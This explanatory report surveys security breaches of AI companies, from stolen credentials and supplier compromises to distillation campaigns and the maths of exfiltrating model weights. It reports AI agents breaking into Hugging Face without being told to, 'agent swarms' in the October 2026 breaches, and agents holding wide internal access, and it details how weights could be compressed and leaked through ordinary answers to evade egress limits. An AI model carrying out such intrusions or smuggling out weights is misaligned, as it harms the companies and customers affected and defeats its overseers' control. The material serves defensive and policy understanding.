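# Breaches of AI companies, and how AI could make them worse

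## What do AI companies hold that intruders want, and how does a break-in work?

A breach occurs when someone gains access to a computer system or the information on it without the owner's permission. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models suffer breaches for the same reasons as banks and hospitals: staff reuse passwords, software has flaws, and suppliers are careless. But AI companies also hold files that are very expensive to produce and would fit on a shelf of hard drives, and their models have become good at breaking into computers. In July 2026, as OpenAI describes in its technical report, AI models it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, though no person had told them to.

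### What there is to steal

An AI company's most valuable possession is usually a set of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The US research organisation RAND (2024) calls them the "crown jewels" in its study of how to protect them, because they condense the data, research and great deal of computing that went into the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. A thief avoids that expense and needs only two things to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND priced at under half a cent for about every 750 words. The other is knowledge of the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. Some companies release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, so guarding one particular copy of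 those weights is pointless.

A thief who steals source code and training methods can use them to improve every model they go on to build, whereas stolen weights give them one finished model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the RAND study, reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method, so an amateur could do little with one except sell it. Methods are also much harder to guard than weights, which a company can lock on a few servers. A company's methods are spread across code, slides, chat messages and researchers' memories, and some of the most important are short enough to explain in a casual conversation.

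AI companies also hold their customers' data. People type medical questions and draft contracts into chatbots, and businesses connect chatbots to their own files. An intruder who reaches stored prompts and documents has in effect breached the customers as well.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that a system uses to check who is requesting access. Most intruders want them for the access they give, which may include access to another company's systems. Intruders may also want computing power, which they can use without moving the hardware. An intruder who controls a company's specialised chips can run jobs on them at the company's expense.

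The models inside a company may also be stronger than anything it sells. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies use their newest models in-house for weeks or months before any release. Anthropic, for instance, used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced it only on 7 April. An intruder would gain more by stealing such a model than a public one, though Delaney and colleagues doubt that it is any easier to steal.

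### Who would want it

Criminals mostly want money, and they can turn customer data, credentials and computing power into money fairly directly. Competitors want methods. States may want both methods and weights, for military or economic advantage. Insiders (employees and contractors) may want any of these things or may simply hold a grudge, and they start with access that outsiders have to gain.

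RAND sorts intruders by what they can bring to a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same scale:

| Class | People and time | Budget | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with some security experience, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, or better hackers attacking at random |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
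| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4. Standard state operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5. Top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

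RAND puts insiders in the third row because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate, even though the defences differ. A resentful researcher doesn't need anything like a million dollars or nine accomplices to belong there. The leading states can run operations of the size in the fourth row more than a hundred times a year.

Companies also make their own lists of attackers. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* quotes a policy, since revised, in which Anthropic promised to protect certain models against most attackers on a list that included criminal groups, corporate espionage teams, its own employees and state programmes using broad, untargeted methods. The promise did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

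Since 2026, the list of intruders has also had to include AI agents. The scale fits them poorly because it measures attackers in people, months and dollars, and an agent can do skilled work without increasing the number of people.

### One intrusion from start to finish

MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of how attackers behave, divides intrusions into fourteen stages, from reconnaissance to the final damage. Five events are enough to follow most public cases. The invented company below has 200 employees, trains a language model and sells access to it. Its intruders are a criminal group of the third class.

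**First access.** The group learns from job adverts and conference talks which software the company runs. Someone has left one of these programs, a web tool for tracking experiments, reachable from the open internet. The tool has a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its settings that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. Its maker released a fix three weeks ago, but nobody at the company has installed it. The group uses an exploit, which is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability, to take control of one server.

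If the maker had not known of the flaw, it would have been a zero-day, so called because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. No fix exists for a zero-day, so even a company that installs every update promptly is exposed. The group could also have broken in without a flaw in the company's own software. It could have tricked an employee into giving up a password, which is called social engineering. Or it could have used a supply-chain attack, reaching the company through software or a supplier that the company trusts, for example by adding malicious code to a free software component that the company's engineers install every week.

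**Stolen credentials.** The server holds little of interest except an access key that an engineer once saved in a settings file to avoid typing it. The group copies the key and no longer needs the exploit, because it can log in as the engineer. Anyone who glances at the company's records would think the engineer was working.

**Privilege escalation** means gaining more rights on a system than one was given. The engineer's key opens the company's code but not the storage where the weights are. But an old mistake in the settings lets any engineer's account issue new keys, including ones with administrator rights, so the group issues itself an administrator key.

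**Lateral movement** is going from one compromised system to others connected to it, or, as the security vendor CyberArk puts it, trying to "move through your environment". The group goes from the experiment tracker to the code store, and from there to the machines that train the model. It spends most of this stage finding out where things are, because it has never seen the company's network before.

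The last step is **exfiltration**, copying data out of the victim's systems. Code and training notes are small enough to copy out within minutes. RAND says that the weights of the largest models take up terabytes, and that their size helps the defender because such a large transfer is easier to spot or block. The group can copy the weights slowly and hope that nobody notices, or it can settle for the code and customer records and demand a ransom.

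Real intrusions are messier, because attackers double back, get stuck, and repeat the cycle of finding new credentials and entering new systems several times. The company in this story could have stopped the attack at any of the five points, for example by installing the fix or having keys expire after a day. Security specialists use the term "defence in depth" for having several independent protections, so that when one fails another still works.

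The group did nothing clever, which is also realistic. RAND catalogued 38 ways to get at model weights, some as drastic as an armed break-in, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the list to 44 for training methods. The twenty or so experts they consulted judged several of these feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed credentials or wrong settings, social engineering, and tampering with software components. These methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts gave judgements, not counts of actual attacks. Counting attacks would have its own problem, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The public record therefore leans towards intruders who got caught or wanted attention.

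### Agents, sandboxes and safeguards

Unlike a plain chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an AI agent carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that agents do this "with little to no human oversight". An agent that has to repair a program runs it, reads the error message, changes a line and runs it again. An agent hunting for a vulnerability works in much the same way. Agents also need credentials to do their work. According to Delaney and colleagues, models inside AI companies often have access to training systems, security controls and even model weights, so an agent may already hold the kind of access that the invented criminals spent weeks acquiring.

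A sandbox is a computing environment that isolates whatever runs in it from other systems. Researchers use sandboxes to study malicious software, and AI companies use them to let an agent take actions that would do harm on a real network. The isolation depends on the software that enforces it, which can have vulnerabilities like any other software.

Safeguards are the trained refusals and separate filters that block dangerous requests to a model. If a user asks a public chatbot to break into a named company, the model should refuse, and if it does not, a filter should catch the exchange. Some users get past these safeguards with cleverly worded requests, which is called jailbreaking.

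AI companies switch off a model's safeguards when they test how well it can hack, because a model that refuses every task scores zero however skilled it is. They need to know how skilled it is because safeguards can fail, and because a thief with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away. OpenAI runs ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities, without the filters it applies for customers, to estimate the most the model could do. Anthropic has tested "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack the usual safety filters, for similar reasons. The reasoning is sound, but during the test a model with strong hacking skills works on hacking problems without its usual safeguards, so the company relies heavily on the sandbox to keep it away from other people's computers.

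### Target, tool or attacker

AI can play three roles in a breach, and people often conflate them when they discuss "AI hacking". *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews with more than 20 specialists in industry, government and research, treats all three as current problems.

AI is the target when the intruder is after the model, the company that built it or the data that passes through it. The invented break-in was of this kind, and no AI did any of the hacking. An AI product can be a target as well as a way in. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker plants text where an AI system will read it, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows it as an instruction.

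AI is the tool when a person uses a model to attack someone, whether or not the target is an AI company. The relevant measure is uplift, or how much more the attacker achieves with AI than they would without it. A criminal who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a fraudulent email gets only a tiny uplift.

AI is the attacker when an agent carries out an intrusion that no person asked for. The agent may break into another company's server to finish an ordinary task that somebody gave it, without bearing anyone ill will. Punishment deters at least some criminals, but there is no obvious reason it would deter an agent.

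The parts can overlap, as in July 2026, when AI agents were the attackers and an AI company was the target. Tool and attacker are the hardest to tell apart, because an agent working for a criminal may choose nearly every step itself. An agent counts as an attacker only if no person decided that there should be a break-in. If a criminal names a victim and leaves the rest to an agent, the agent is still a tool.

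## How have AI companies been breached by ordinary means?

Most of the intruders known to have broken into AI companies used stolen credentials, unprotected servers or a careless supplier, and in most cases nobody has reported that AI helped them. Victims or investigators found signs of AI agents in two cases from the autumn of 2026, but as far as anyone has said, those intruders also got in by old methods.

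### Staff systems

Early in 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's products and technology. According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, the intruder took details about the design of OpenAI's technology but apparently no training data, algorithms, results or customer data. How the intruder got in has never become public. OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023, and the public learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. OpenAI had not confirmed the breach when ITPro wrote about it.

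According to ITPro, OpenAI kept quiet about the breach because the intruder had taken no customer or partner data and the company believed the intruder was an individual with no ties to a government. Morris (2024) reports in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* that OpenAI did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency either.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He said a state such as China could have got into the same messaging systems just as easily. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. The company says the memo had nothing to do with it, while The Information reported that OpenAI dismissed him for allegedly leaking information to journalists.

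Aschenbrenner's objection holds up even if OpenAI was right about the intruder, because one intruder's identity reveals little about who else could have got in the same way. A staff forum is a good place to steal methods, since researchers discuss them there. OpenAI saw no need to warn its customers because the breach involved no customer data, but Aschenbrenner was worried about stolen methods.

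### Exposed and poorly guarded systems

Hugging Face lets people run small AI applications, called Spaces, on its servers. An application often needs a key to an outside service, so its owner can store the key with Hugging Face as a "secret" that visitors cannot see. On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces earlier that week and suspected that someone had read some of these secrets. It cancelled some of the access tokens stored as secrets, emailed the affected users, hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement and data protection authorities. It also advised users to replace their keys. It did not explain how the intruder had got in or how many secrets were at risk.

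A store of other people's keys is an attractive target because one break-in can lead to hundreds more, at companies whose only mistake was trusting the store. The main remedy is to cancel the keys quickly, but this works only if the company notices the theft before the thief uses the keys.

In January 2025, DeepSeek had a database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it within minutes of starting to examine the Chinese company's public systems, just after its R1 model had made it famous around the world. The database held more than a million log entries, including secret keys and users' chats in plain text, and a visitor could have altered it as well as read it. DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz reported it, and Wiz published its findings on 29 January.

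DeepSeek has never said whether anyone malicious accessed the database before Wiz did. Wiz therefore proved that the data was exposed, but not that anyone stole it. Because the database was open, even the amateurs at the bottom of RAND's scale could have copied everything in it without an exploit or a stolen password.

### Suppliers

OpenAI used to pay Mixpanel, a web analytics company, to track how people used the website where developers manage their access to OpenAI's models. In November 2025 Mixpanel detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages and found that an attacker had exported a dataset from part of its systems. It gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data on 25 November, and OpenAI announced the breach the next day. The attacker had taken names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account IDs, but no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details.

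Most of the people affected were developers. OpenAI later added that Mixpanel may also have recorded a limited number of ChatGPT users who had sent in help requests or logged in to the developer site. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and stressed, fairly, that nobody had entered its own infrastructure. But these customers had given their names to OpenAI, and many had probably never heard of Mixpanel. A list of developers' email addresses would also be useful to someone planning to steal OpenAI keys, who could send those developers fake OpenAI warnings.

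An attack on LiteLLM involved a longer chain of suppliers. LiteLLM is a free software component that lets a program send requests to many companies' models in a single format. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP put credential-stealing code into two releases of it. LiteLLM's maintainers traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner they ran automatically on their code. The same group had tampered with Trivy some days earlier. Developers who installed either LiteLLM release risked having any keys on their machines stolen.

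One victim was Mercor, which recruits professionals to write and grade training material for AI models, and so handles both their personal details and AI companies' data. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a second group, Lapsus$, deliberately targeted Mercor and used the LiteLLM compromise to get in. Lapsus$ allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data. Several groups of people whose details leaked have sued Mercor, and Meta paused its contracts with it.

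In April 2026, Anthropic was offering Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies and non-profits because the model was skilled at exploiting vulnerabilities, but a small group of outsiders also gained access. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's services. The group knew from the Mercor data how Anthropic had named earlier models, and used this to guess correctly where Mythos was online. The contractor's worker shared the access with others.

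Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the group gave the model only simple jobs, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. The outsiders could use Mythos, but nobody has reported that they obtained its weights.

The group learned where to look from names leaked in the Mercor breach, but it also needed a working login, which the contractor's worker already had. If Anthropic or its supplier had limited that login to the models the worker was supposed to use, the group would presumably have received an error message even after guessing the address correctly. Tom's Hardware therefore goes too far in concluding that Anthropic "was breached because of a breach at Mercor".

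The article also extends the chain back to Delve, a company that helped LiteLLM obtain security certificates and was accused of producing worthless ones. This link is even weaker because TeamPCP got in through the scanner, although a bad certificate may mean that nobody examined LiteLLM's defences properly.

### Companies that run models for others

Inference is running a trained model to answer requests. Many businesses want to use open-weight models without buying the chips to run them, so they pay an inference provider. The provider's servers have to read every prompt to answer it. Customers may also store datasets or the keys to their own systems with the provider.

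Fireworks AI, founded in 2022, is one of the largest of these providers, with more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that an intruder was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder used them to read settings that a limited number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, which are automated tests of a model. The settings included keys to the customers' other services. Fireworks initially said it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets or prompts. It has not said how the intruder obtained the credentials.

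On 9 November Fireworks disclosed that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. It also disclosed a second break-in. On 23 October attackers hit an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and the next day an intruder used that company to reach the machines and run a job on them. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day, according to the Chinese news report *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). In Bloomberg's story, carried by Claims Journal as *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a person familiar with the matter put the number of files involved at tens of thousands, but the story quotes no official count.

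#### What the thieves wanted

Fireworks blamed a financially motivated group that practises "LLMjacking", which means stealing access to large language models and reselling it while the victim pays the bill. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, quotes Google researchers who had seen such thieves run up more than $100,000 in charges in a day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access.

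Wiz watched part of this business. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) follows two corporate keys stolen in one of that month's breaches, without naming the company that lost them. Within half an hour of the theft, someone tested both keys with a single request each. For several days the keys received very little traffic, just enough to check that they still worked. Then someone used one of them to send about 800,000 requests in thirty hours, and roughly 90% succeeded. A company that looked only for a sudden jump in its bill would have missed the theft until this surge began, days after the best time to cancel the key.

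#### What happened to Fireworks's customers

Three well-known companies have traced incidents to Fireworks. Uber, one of them, had set up cloud storage for Fireworks and given it credentials. On 7 October someone used those credentials to read drivers' licence data. Because the credentials were valid, the access looked normal and didn't trigger Uber's alerts. Fireworks warned Uber two days later, and Uber cut the connection.

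The theft at Fireworks also affected Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records of its coding agents' work, and some of those records still contained credentials. Those credentials led to Cursor's marketplace serving a tampered version of an extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for about eleven hours on 29 October. Developers who had no dealings with Fireworks could therefore have installed malicious code.

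Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, had some of its customers' conversations with its AI assistant exposed through Fireworks AI, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small amount of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November. Fireworks did not warn that real customer data might be involved until 6 November. Notion received the final dataset on 8 November, found chat transcripts in it and contacted the affected customers the next day. The incident involved fewer than 1% of workspaces (the shared areas where customers keep their documents), and most transcripts had no label showing who had written them.

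The German site KIberblick points out in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) that Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep none of Notion's data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks still had some. Yet 杨 reports that Fireworks found no evidence of leaked prompts or answers and described its inference service as keeping nothing by default. Both accounts may be true, because Notion's transcripts came from a feature that sorted chats to show customers how they were using AI, and Fireworks may have counted them as a dataset rather than live traffic.

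David also points out that none of the companies has confirmed that a single intrusion caused all three incidents. The dates are consistent with that, and each company points to Fireworks, but Fireworks was broken into twice and did not say who carried out the second break-in.

#### Signs of AI in the October breaches

The claim that AI played no part is weakest for the Fireworks breach. Read and McCarthy list nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed incidents in October 2026. Three of them (Fireworks, the coding tool OpenCode and the command-line company Warp) reported signs of an "agent swarm", meaning many AI agents attacking at once. Fireworks has not published enough detail to show what any agents did.

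The companies gave different causes for the breaches. Fireworks and two others blamed stolen credentials, Warp suspected a supplier, and OpenCode pointed to an old system. Read and McCarthy found no single vulnerability that connected the nine. The methods were familiar, though agents could well have helped criminals make more attempts in a month than they otherwise would have, which would explain why so many companies were breached in such a short time. One of the nine, the hosting company Zeabur, is shutting down because of its incident.

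*Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that companies had disclosed another twenty related incidents by 23 November, and that requests for Wiz's emergency help tripled. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, so it has some interest in the alarm, and publicity may have led companies to check their own logs more closely. Even so, twenty disclosures in about three weeks looks unusually high.

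#### The prompt thefts behind OpenRouter

OpenRouter is a gateway that passes a customer's prompt to one of many inference providers that run the requested model. The customer can ask for "zero data retention", which means the provider should not routinely store the prompt or the answer after handling the request.

Researchers at the security company Dragos, led by HD Moore, checked what happened to prompts sent to popular AI services. Between July and November 2026 they sent about two million prompts, each containing a web link and a unique set of fake Amazon cloud keys. The keys belonged to an empty account, so nobody could steal anything with them (*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, 2026). If someone tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read and where they had sent it. The researchers published their results on 19 November,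 according to KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026).

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest case. Intruders had been inside at least three providers, one of them since mid-July, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In late October the researchers sent one provider a couple of hundred keys during a few short periods, each key in a single request, and the thief got every one. The provider had rejected some of these requests before a model ran, so the thief must have been copying traffic where it first arrived. The thief tried some of the keys within hours.

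Dragos planted only fake secrets, but the same servers were handling genuine requests, which the company thinks the thieves almost certainly copied too. Some of the stolen prompts carried the zero-retention setting. The setting controls what a provider does with a prompt after answering it, so it doesn't protect against someone who copies the prompt on arrival.

AI also played a small part in these thefts. On 1 November one attacker used ARTEX, an AI-driven hacking tool, but only to check that keys they already had still worked. ARTEX is free, and McCarthy and Ramati found many unrelated people using it, so its use does little to identify the attacker.

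OpenRouter responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It dropped three providers and notified customers who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's offering of one model), some only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no sign of a break-in at its own company and is adapting the Dragos method to keep testing its providers.

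By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers it dropped, and Dragos has not named the three that intruders got into. The two groups may differ, because OpenRouter was also acting on signs that some providers had broken their own data policies. In its notice, OpenRouter links to public statements from Novita, Phala and Together but does not say whether it dropped any of them. Together's statement is about prompts that leaked in June and July.

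Some prompts leaked without any break-in. On one marketplace, where the cheapest seller gets the request, sellers turned on logging and kept the requests they received. Systems at a Chinese AI company, which Dragos did not name, opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, responded to OpenRouter's announcement on 24 November. MiniMax said that its security monitoring had copied links from some requests, including ones marked for zero retention, and had opened some of those links. It has since turned this off on the routes it identified, and it found no other disclosure of prompts or answers in the requests it checked.

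### What the cases have in common

| When | Where | Way in | What the intruder got | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | OpenAI's staff forum | Unknown | Details of how its technology works | New York Times, July 2024 |
| May 2024 | Hugging Face Spaces | Unknown | Possibly users' stored keys | Hugging Face detected it |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | Database with no password | Chats and keys lay open; no known theft | Wiz found it |
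| November 2025 | Mixpanel, a supplier to OpenAI | Fraudulent text messages | OpenAI customers' names, emails and account details | Mixpanel detected it |
| March 2026 | Mercor, a supplier to AI companies | Malicious code in LiteLLM | Allegedly about 4 terabytes, including personal details | Lapsus$ claimed it |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos | A contractor's login and a guessed address | Use of a restricted model | Bloomberg reported it |
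| October 2026 | Fireworks | Stolen credentials, then a cloud supplier | Customers' keys, billing details, datasets and incomplete weights | Fireworks detected it |
| July to November 2026 | Three unnamed inference providers | Unknown | Customers' prompts | Dragos planted fake keys |

In most of these cases, attackers got in with keys or stole them, and often they did both. No zero-day appears in the published accounts, but half the rows have no public explanation of the first step, so some of those attacks could have used one.

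Companies often lost data that other companies had collected. OpenAI's customers depended on Mixpanel's defences, and Notion's customers depended on those of Fireworks, whose research machines depended in turn on a cloud company. Nobody had entered OpenAI's own systems, and Notion said much the same about its own. Where a breach happens matters to customers mainly because it affects who has to fix the problem.

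Thefts of research are probably the breaches most often missing from the public record. Uber and Notion had customers or drivers to warn. OpenAI, by its account, lost only its own ideas in 2023, and decided that it didn't need to tell the public. Other companies that reasoned the same way would be missing from the table unless an employee talked to a journalist. The table therefore likely overrepresents thefts of customer data, even though a rival or a foreign government might much prefer the contents of a staff forum.

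Companies also cannot disclose breaches they have not noticed. Three providers missed intruders whom Dragos caught by planting fake keys, and one of those intrusions had begun in mid-July. Even this method catches only intruders who try the keys. A criminal who wants to resell computing power will try one within hours, but an intelligence agency could read the same prompts for years without ever doing so.

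## Have the weights of an AI model been stolen, and what could a thief do with them?

Of the breaches described so far, the one at Fireworks came closest to stealing a model, because the intruder accessed incomplete weights belonging to some of its customers. Those weights probably came mostly from open-weight models or adaptations of them, so the intruder may have got little that was secret. For earlier years, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025.

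The lack of any publicly known theft is fairly good evidence that criminals had not taken a leading company's weights by the end of 2025, but poor evidence that states had not. A theft becomes public only if the company notices it, works out what was taken and tells people, which OpenAI chose not to do after its 2023 forum breach. A criminal group that stole a famous model would probably try to sell it or demand a ransom, and somebody would hear about it. An intelligence agency could run the model in its own data centre and say nothing.

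A company might also learn of a theft by finding the stolen copy. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that records when and where the copy originated. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second, and it survived ordinary further training, but the paper did not test it against a thief who tried to remove it. The company can read the watermark only if it obtains the stolen weights, which is unlikely if the thief keeps them on a private server.

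### Insiders and leaks

A company can lose a model, or the knowledge of how to build one, without anyone breaking in. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had access to hundreds of confidential files and copied them to a personal cloud account starting in 2022, while secretly involved with technology companies in China. US prosecutors brought charges in March 2024, and a jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. The files described the chips Google uses for AI and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. They contained no model weights, but they would have helped a competitor train its own models.

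Weights have leaked. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes LLaMA as one of the first open-weight models available to the research community. About a week after Meta began sharing the weights, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anybody download them. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people had already saved and shared them. Bengio and colleagues point out that removing a model from the big hosting sites deters casual users, but determined users can still find copies elsewhere.

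Meta had given the weights to many people and relied on all of them to keep a promise, so nobody had to defeat its security to leak them. The leak doesn't contradict Bengio and colleagues' finding, because they were counting thefts, but the result for Meta was much the same as if a thief had published the files.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation is training one model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use. To do so, they need only enough accounts on the competitor's public service.

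In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026), OpenAI reported an attempt to extract its models' "protected reasoning", the working a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI normally hides this reasoning from users. It is valuable training material because it shows how the model reached an answer. The people behind the campaign found a way to make a model repeat, in plain text, hidden reasoning from a different conversation. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

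Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI traced the activity back to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so no single account would have stood out. By 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI blamed a "core cluster" of the activity on people working for Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It published no evidence for this and told Johnson that it was withholding further details for security reasons.

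Other campaigns were much bigger. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that DeepSeek had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude. It also says that Anthropic identified the companies behind the campaigns from internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, what other firms had seen. The law and policy site Just Security puts MiniMax's total at over 13 million exchanges. It also describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated traffic. When Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours.

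The US government has sided with the companies. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a White House memo accused China of a deliberate, industrial-scale campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI then named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory (September 2026). The advisory describes distillation as a legitimate technique but calls its unauthorised use the core of these companies' strategy. It contains at least one error, because it lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, and Anthropic didn't release that model until late September 2025. Anthropic's own account is better evidence that the campaigns happened, but neither document establishes how much they contributed to the Chinese models.

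A thief gets a better model by stealing its weights than by distilling it. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled from another through its public service usually perform significantly worse than the original. Researchers have also recovered one complete layer of a model's real weights by querying it, but a large model has many layers. A distilled copy can still be dangerous, because whoever copies a model's hacking skills need not copy its refusals. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, a follow-up from November 2026, treats distillation as a safety problem for similar reasons.

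*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises OpenAI's experiments on coding and defensive security, in which small models trained on a large model's exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries of it. OpenAI has since made the reasoning harder to extract. In an internal test, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei rightly objects that honest customers pay for this reasoning and need to read it, because it is often the earliest sign that an agent has stopped following orders.

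### How long it takes to copy the weights

An outsider who wants the actual weights has to transfer a very large file. If a model has a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights) and the company stores each one in a single byte, the file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and a little over 9 days at 10 megabits per second, a hundredth of that speed.

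| Storage for each parameter | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 100 kilobits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 18.5 days | 5 years |
| One byte | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 2.5 years |
| One bit | 125 gigabytes | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |

If a company's servers can send data out at full speed, a thief might steal a model overnight. Slowing the connection gives security staff days or months to notice. The company can also cap the total amount of data that leaves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that, however they got in. Such a limit therefore works even against methods of attack that the company hasn't thought of.

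But the servers exist to send answers to customers, and too strict a limit would block those answers too. Brown and colleagues model a service with 100 million daily users who each receive about ten pages of text. Together, those users would legitimately download about 3 terabytes a day, nearly as much as the 3.6 terabytes of weights in the example. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, since text shrinks much more than weights do, and then setting a lower limit. For the most capable models, it proposes a more drastic design in which the strong model only answers short questions from a weaker one, which writes the text the customer sees.

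#### Getting round the limit

A thief can also compress the weights. The usual methods shrink a model by up to about four times, because the result still has to run quickly. A thief doesn't need that, so they can compress the weights much further and repair the damage later with some extra training. Brown and colleagues tried this on two small models and scored them on a multiple-choice exam where guessing gets about 25%. When they cut a model of 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to just over one, its score after repair fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. A model of 7 billion parameters did much worse, falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at one and a half bits, though they gave it far less repair training. They have some evidence that larger models compress better, but it comes from how closely the compressed numbers match the originals, and they did not test whether a large model still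 works afterwards.

A thief can also take the weights slowly, but the longer the theft lasts, the more likely the company is to notice. In Brown and colleagues' scenario, the thief already controls the server and hides small pieces of the weights in ordinary answers to as many as 200,000 accounts. They assume that the company has a one in a thousand chance of catching the thief each day. If the service sends only text, taking the full weights lasts about 16 years, and the chance of finishing unnoticed is about 0.25%. Compressing the weights to 1/32 of their size cuts the time to about six months and raises the chance to 83%. If users also receive a picture a day, the full weights take about four months and the compressed ones about four days.

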